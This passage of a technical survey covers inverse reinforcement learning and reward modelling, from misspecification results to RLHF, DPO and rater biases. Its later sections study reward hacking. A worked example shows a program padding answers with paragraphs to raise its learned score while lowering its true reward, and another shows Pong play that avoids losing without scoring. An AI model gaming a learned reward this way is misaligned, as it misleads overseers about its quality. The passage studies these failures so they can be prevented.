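2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table.
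3. Those three explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

A related trick reverses any sensible explanation of behaviour. Negating the reward, and having the planner negate whatever reward it receives, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly longer. A driver who wants to arrive at work is then described as one who wants to avoid arriving and chooses the worst possible actions for that goal.

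The argument's weak point is the phrase "a few lines". If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as probable a priori. Suppose the shortest program for a driver's behaviour works by computing what the driver wants and how the driver plans. The degenerate explanations would then need extra code beyond that program, and simplicity could favour the sensible explanation. So the argument also needs the sensible explanation to be considerably longer than the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann defend this claim but present it as a conjecture.

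The evidence offered for the conjecture is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to state how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their own minds about it. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but they don't measure the length of any program.

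The practical solution is to make assumptions about people, as Armstrong and Mindermann also recommend. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. For the driver with a habit, a learner might assume that habits need repetition. It could then recover the true weight of −0.5 by looking only at unusual trips, on which the driver would take the bridge 38% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. The observations don't prove such assumptions, but many of the assumptions are much more believable than the claim that the driver wants to avoid work.

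### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

A model of the demonstrator can be wrong and still lead to a useful reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when this happens for three models, assuming unlimited data. The looser of its two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

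| The learner assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Tolerates no errors in the model | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann choice over Q* | Tolerates any demonstrator whose best actions are the most likely ones | Tolerates only a wrong rationality parameter |
| Maximum causal entropy | Tolerates some errors, with no simple description | Tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy |

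(For Boltzmann choice, the demonstrator must also take every action sometimes, a condition that Skalse and Abate think most algorithms could do without.)

The optimality model is so fragile because the learner assumes that every action it sees is one of the best and that every other action is worse. The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes better. Suppose a driver takes the worse option 40% of the time at each of two junctions, although the mistake reduces reward by 0.1 at one and by 10 at the other. A Boltzmann learner with a rationality parameter of 1 still identifies the better option at both. But it infers a reward loss of 0.41 for each mistake, so it can't identify which one matters more and would fail the stricter standard.

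Maximum causal entropy doesn't have the same tolerance because the most likely action under this model may not be the best. Suppose one road leads to work with a reward of 0, and another leads to a junction with two onward roads, each with a reward of −0.1. The bonus for having a choice raises the value of the second road to 0.59, so the model's driver takes it 64% of the time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for the stricter standard and notes that the error in the entropy weight may vary in any way with the true reward.

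The driver with a habit violates the Boltzmann model by choosing the worse crossing more often than the better one. The driver who believes there is a toll plans with the wrong model of the tunnel, and the short-sighted driver gives the future too little weight. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities or the discount factor the demonstrator uses.

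Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities would do little harm, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. However small the error, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

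Potential shaping explains how assuming the wrong discount factor can lead the learner to the wrong rewards. Suppose the driver has the small rewards from the earlier table and a discount factor of 0.88, but the learner assumes 0.9. The driver takes the bridge on 62% of trips. The large rewards fit this behaviour perfectly at 0.9, so the learner may return them. At the driver's own discount factor, those large rewards make the tunnel better than the bridge by 1.5 (−88 against −89.5).

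This worst-case example uses rewards of about 100 to explain a preference of 0.5, and a learner that penalizes large rewards would prefer the small ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set includes the true reward. But large errors in the model can mislead the learner without such extreme rewards, as in the example of the short-sighted driver, where the rewards were 1 and −3.

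Skalse and Abate also proved in the 2024 paper that, in every model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to inferring the opposite preference. For example, a driver with a weight of 0.01 on the bridge takes it on 50.25% of trips, and one with a weight of −0.01 takes it on 49.75%. This matters less if the driver really is almost indifferent, because choosing the wrong crossing then reduces the reward by only 0.01 per trip.

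The positive result about the rationality parameter β depends on unlimited data. After only a few trips, a β that is too high still makes the learner overconfident.

### Learning from people who are never optimal

Some recent work replaces a detailed model of mistakes with a limit on the loss they cause. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner several demonstrators and a declared limit on each one's loss. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

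Strict optimality allowed only weights of zero for the irregular river driver, who takes the bridge on 30% of trips. If the driver may lose up to 0.2 in reward per trip, and the back streets have no weight, the bridge's weight can be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.29. Each further demonstrator can only rule out part of this range. Kim and colleagues fix the overall scale of the rewards, because otherwise any weights could meet the 0.2 limit if they were scaled down enough.

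Two proven guarantees assume that the declared limits are true. The inferred rewards are nearly right if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. They can also be nearly right when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if each seriously wrong reward conflicts with what at least one demonstrator did.

Their main experiment resembles the example of the driver with the outdated belief. On a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew about only some of them and planned as if the rest didn't exist. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy, measured under the learned reward, so zero is best.

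| What the demonstrators knew | Learner | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knew one more shortcut | Limits on loss | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew one different shortcut | Limits on loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, most of them walked past any given shortcut. Maximum entropy treated this common behaviour as evidence about the reward, so adding demonstrators hardly helped. The new method could learn from the one demonstrator who used the shortcut. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when a small language model learned to use five arithmetic tools from five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The reward learned with their method scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for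 maximum entropy.

The results are good evidence that reward learning can still work when different people are ignorant of different things. They would be less encouraging if everyone shared the same false belief, such as that an abolished toll was still charged. The method also needs the limits on loss, which are hard to know without knowing the reward. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

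### Learning from people who are still learning

The assumption that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy is false for anyone new to a task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who sees a newcomer's actions but not the newcomer's rewards, and proved results for two kinds of newcomer.

One kind of newcomer has an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero. The observer can predict that this newcomer's latest action in each state is the best one. In the simplest setting, with a single repeated choice, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the upper limit on the newcomer's total loss. But the observer can't learn how strong the newcomer's preferences are. A driver who takes the bridge every day from the start loses nothing, whether they love it or are indifferent.

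The other kind makes Boltzmann choices using reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. An observer who knows β can recover the strength of the preferences by converting the overall choice frequencies into rewards. Suppose a driver new to the city takes the bridge on half of the first ten trips and on 30% of trips after that, which corresponds to a true weight of −0.85. The observer's estimate is −0.41 after 20 trips, −0.75 after 100 and −0.84 after 1,000. The early exploration distorts the estimate less as trips accumulate, although an observer who ignored the first ten trips would have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks in this way if the newcomer learns fast enough and keeps trying every option.

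These are theorems about idealized learners, and they come without tests on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Boltzmann choice doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. The results also require the newcomer's mistakes to fade, which may not happen. A driver who wrongly believes that a tunnel has a toll may avoid it and never find out that it is free.

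## Which assumptions did later reward modelling keep?

Reward modelling uses people's judgements to train a function that scores behaviour or text, then trains a program to get high scores. Usually, a person compares two video clips or two answers to a question and picks the better one. The scoring function, called a reward model, has the same role as the reward w · φ in IRL. Most reward models also keep the assumption that people make Boltzmann choices.

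### From demonstrations to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned to comparisons because some tasks are too hard to demonstrate. Nobody can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move, but people can often recognize good movement when they see it. The system runs three processes at once:

1. A program acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
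2. A person watches pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip or marks them as equal.
3. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons and no hand-written reward function.

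### Two options give the Bradley–Terry formula

Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of exp(reward)/Z, where Z is a sum over every possible route. If there are only two options, with rewards r₁ and r₂, Z has only two terms:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

= 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and it depends only on the gap between the rewards.

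| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

If the irregular river driver compared two trips that differed only in the crossing, the fitted weight of −0.85 on the bridge would predict a preference for the bridge 30% of the time. The driver actually took the bridge on the same share of trips. Christiano and colleagues' clips are like short routes, because a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step.

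Comparisons avoid the hardest computation in the older methods. The person chose between two options that the learner can also see, so the learner doesn't have to add up all possible routes or know where each action would have led. Near-duplicate routes are no longer a problem either, because listing the tunnel's second tube as a separate road can't affect a comparison between the bridge and the first tube.

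The formula predates IRL by decades. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons, and in 1959 Luce published a general rule for choosing among any number of options. Christiano and colleagues credit this older work and compare their rewards to Elo ratings in chess, with a reward gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points. Reward models and maximum-entropy IRL share a mathematical form, but this doesn't show that one descended from the other.

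Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the original formula, someone comparing clips with a reward gap of 10 would pick the worse one only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a single slip of attention could distort the learned reward. With the change, the predicted error rate never falls below 5%.

### The same form in training language models

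Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to train a language model on human preferences. The model first learns to imitate high-quality answers, which is direct copying of demonstrations. It then produces pairs of answers for people to compare, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

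E[ r(x, y) ] − c × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the learned reward. The policy π is the language model in training, and π_ref is the model from the first stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and c sets the penalty for moving. (Most papers call this constant β, but it isn't the rationality parameter.) The best policy for this objective is

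π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/c ) / Z(x)

The formula has the same form as the 2008 path model in Snoswell and colleagues' derivation, with the reference model in place of the probabilities due to chance. If π_ref gave every answer the same probability, the penalty would amount to an entropy bonus and the result would be ordinary Boltzmann choice. The exponential described how a person chose routes in the 2008 model, but here it describes the trained program, while the Bradley–Terry formula describes the person.

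Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 2. The best policy gives B 45% of the time when c = 1 and 86% of the time when c = 0.5.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = c ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + c ln Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. In the example with c = 1, B's probability rises to 4.5 times its old value and A's falls to 0.61 times its old value. The difference between the logarithms of these two ratios is 2, which is the reward gap. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains π on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

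In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual method in sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. But it makes the same assumptions about people, because the language model represents the reward implicitly. The comparisons also leave the reward ambiguous, as behaviour did in IRL, because adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes no preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy.

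These formulas are still standard. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives DPO from the same exponential policy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) begins its account with the Bradley–Terry reward model and the penalized objective.

### What stayed and what changed

| Assumption or requirement | Methods of 2004 to 2010 | Typical reward model for language |
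|---|---|---|
| One hidden reward, expressed as a single number | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann choice | Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL | Yes, between two answers |
| One fixed rationality parameter | Usually | Usually |
| One reward for many people | Yes, in the taxi studies | Usually |
| Features | Mostly designed by hand | Learned by a neural network |
| Known transition probabilities | Usually needed | Not needed to fit the reward |
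| Planning for each candidate reward | Usually needed | Not needed to fit the reward |
| Probabilities over rewards | Bayesian IRL only | Usually a single estimate |

Later reward modelling has kept the weighted sum more often than the hand-made features. A typical reward model is a language model with one extra layer, which multiplies the network's internal features by weights and adds them up, so the reward is still w · φ. The network can learn a relevant feature that no designer would have listed, which might have helped with the missing toll on the bridge. It can also learn to reward something irrelevant that correlates with good answers, such as their length.

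Reward modelling also avoids planning a new policy for every reward it considers, which took most of the computing time in early IRL, though it still has to learn a policy. It also gave up the posterior over rewards, which was a greater loss. Christiano and colleagues kept a rough substitute by training several networks and asking people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

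In the taxi studies, the pooled weights at least reproduced the group's totals, but with pooled comparisons there may be no reward that reproduces the group's preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

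Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that better features can increase the error that such cycles cause. If the network can't distinguish A from C, it treats them as one answer that beats B half the time, and the cycle disappears. Richer features reduce the error from confusing different answers, but they can expose more disagreements that no single score can represent. On three datasets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features. The same trade-off applies to DPO. How much it matters for a particular reward model depends on how often its raters disagree in cycles. Adding more raters doesn't fix this by itself.

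### Optimizing a reward instead of matching a person

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whatever the true weights are, because the apprentice's feature totals stay close to the demonstrator's. A program trained on a reward model has no such target to match, and it keeps changing its behaviour as long as the score, minus any penalty, rises.

Suppose the true reward is w · φ and the learned reward is ŵ · φ. If training moves the feature totals from μ_ref to μ(π), the learned reward misjudges the improvement by

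(ŵ − w) · (μ(π) − μ_ref)

The size of this error is at most the distance between the two sets of weights times the distance the totals have moved. In apprenticeship learning, the apprentice's totals end up within ε of the demonstrator's, so even very inaccurate weights do little harm. Hard optimization can move the totals a long way, and it tends to move them in directions where the learned weights overestimate the reward.

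For example, suppose each extra paragraph in an answer has a true weight of −0.1 because it wastes the reader's time, but the learned weight is +0.2. For two answers that differ by one paragraph, the error in the difference in reward is only 0.3. A program that adds 20 paragraphs raises its learned reward by 4 but lowers its true reward by 2.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also optimizes a learned reward at every step, and some of those rewards are badly wrong. But it then compares the new totals with the demonstrator's and corrects the weights. Christiano and colleagues found that reward modelling needs a similar correction. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on almost endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout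 training reduced such failures.

The penalty for moving away from π_ref is another safeguard, because the reward model is most accurate on answers like those it learned from. The penalty offers a guarantee only when the movement is small. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 means no group of answers can gain more than 10 percentage points of probability, but at a divergence of 2 or more the inequality gives no limit. Staying close to π_ref also protects the program only from doing much worse than the reference model, which may not be very good.

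Christiano's essay on Arbital describes Abbeel and Ng's method as mimicry. The method uses a reward as a technical tool, but the apprentice copies every quirk of the expert that a weighted sum of features can detect. Many AI safety researchers had taken little interest in mimicry because it seemed unable to exceed human ability. Christiano replies that the human demonstrators could themselves use AI systems, which would give the apprentice better behaviour to imitate. Christiano thinks the main problem is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way. The 2017 system avoids this problem by letting the program find its own way to a high score, but it loses the protection that comes from matching a person.

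### One model for many kinds of feedback

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) model any feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. The learner needs to know what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Those trajectories |
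| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Those trajectories |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction, with equal probability |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

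Someone who switches off a robot shows that they prefer stopping it to what it was about to do. The learner can combine different pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces are independent given the reward. As the rationality parameter β grows, the model turns into a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option to score at least as well as the others. Maximum margin planning uses the same constraints but adds a margin.

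Jeon and colleagues also derive Boltzmann choice from maximum entropy, requiring only that the person's average reward be within ε of the best option's. The 2008 derivation instead required the choices to match the demonstrator's feature totals. For two options whose rewards differ by 2, an average loss of 0.24 gives β = 1, and an average loss of 0.1 gives β of about 1.5. Their derivation makes the formula a natural default for someone who usually chooses well, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes follow the formula.

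A weakness of the framework is that the learner often has to guess which options were available. If the river driver takes the bridge when the tunnel is closed, and the learner thinks the tunnel was open, the learner will wrongly infer that the driver likes the bridge. Comparisons avoid this problem because the learner is shown both options. But a comparison rules out far fewer rewards than a demonstration does when the learner has the right set of options. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful once the learner had a rough idea of the reward.

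### Raters with biases

A fixed β treats mistakes as random noise of the same strength in every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for comparisons in which the rater's choice looks like the result of a cognitive bias. A language model estimates the probability D of such a bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

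where θ is the threshold at which β is one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1, and 0.02 when D is 0.9. The second comparison then has hardly any influence on the reward. The method looks at the chosen answer, not just the question, so it can still give full weight to a rater who avoids a common trap.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke known biases. In the training data, three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct one. On the larger dataset, the language model chose correctly 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7%, while the variable β raised it to 67.6%.

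Lowering β can't reverse a misleading comparison. When three labels favour the wrong answer and one favours the right one, the right answer gets the higher reward only if β for the misleading labels is less than a third of β for the correct one. The method therefore relies on the judge recognizing the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the variable β outperformed a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point.

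The experiment is good evidence that a fixed β can fail badly when most raters make the same mistake. It is weaker evidence about ordinary feedback, because the researchers constructed the biased labels and each question had a known better answer, which many questions of preference do not. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences to discount risks paternalism.

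### Raters who misjudge the learner

A rater may also have a false belief about the program that will learn from the comparison. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns this preference but still steers badly, it may go over the edge.

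Their model replaces the reward of each clip with the value of its actions, assuming the program then behaves as the rater expects. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the learned policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in value. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 0.5 could lower its value by up to 5. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the program can learn a separate action for every state.

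In a simulated grid with cliffs, simulated raters usually did best when they knew how often the program acted at random. When it did so half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for those who expected perfect behaviour. When it did so 10% of the time, however, raters who expected perfect behaviour did better, averaging 3.11 compared with 1.47 for those who knew the true rate.

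Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences. Before comparing clips of a self-driving car, one group watched a video of it driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred safer driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, the result suggests that a comparison can reflect what raters think the car can do as well as what they want. Showing raters typical examples of the program's current behaviour would be an easy way to correct some of these beliefs.

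### Bringing back uncertainty and demonstrations

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, without indicating how reliable it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes the model probabilistic again. The reward is again w · φ, but the weights and the features are both uncertain and can't be negative. The priors favour values near zero, as Ramachandran and Amir's Laplace prior did, so only a few features should matter for any answer. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

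With 40,000 comparisons and a small language model, the method correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for the standard model. In another test, the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the new method. This substantially reduces a known fault, though using fewer features may have contributed as much as tracking uncertainty.

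Duan and colleagues also trained a language model on the new reward. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one from the new model and one from the original. On average, they preferred the new model's answers 51% of the time and the original's 31%. The comparison shows that the training helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the Bayesian method, because the original model had no further training.

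Other researchers have combined comparisons with demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an early version by Ibarz and colleagues, who treated a person's trajectory as better than any of the program's. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) develops this idea into a method called LEOPARD, which models a demonstration as a Boltzmann choice between that demonstration and the trajectories the program has produced so far. This avoids the sum over all possible trajectories that made maximum-entropy IRL hard to apply to large problems. For example, if the program has produced ten trajectories and a demonstration's reward is 2 higher than each of theirs, its probability under the model is 42%. LEOPARD can also learn from rankings of demonstrations and from failed demonstrations,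 which it treats as worse than the program's behaviour.

On four simulated tasks, LEOPARD clearly beat the common approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Brown and colleagues generated the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when people choose differently. On two of the tasks, demonstrations alone gave better results than mixing types of feedback. The method also assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the program does, now or later. This is reasonable early in training, but it becomes false once the program outperforms the demonstrator. From then on, the demonstrations train the reward model to score the program's best behaviour too low.
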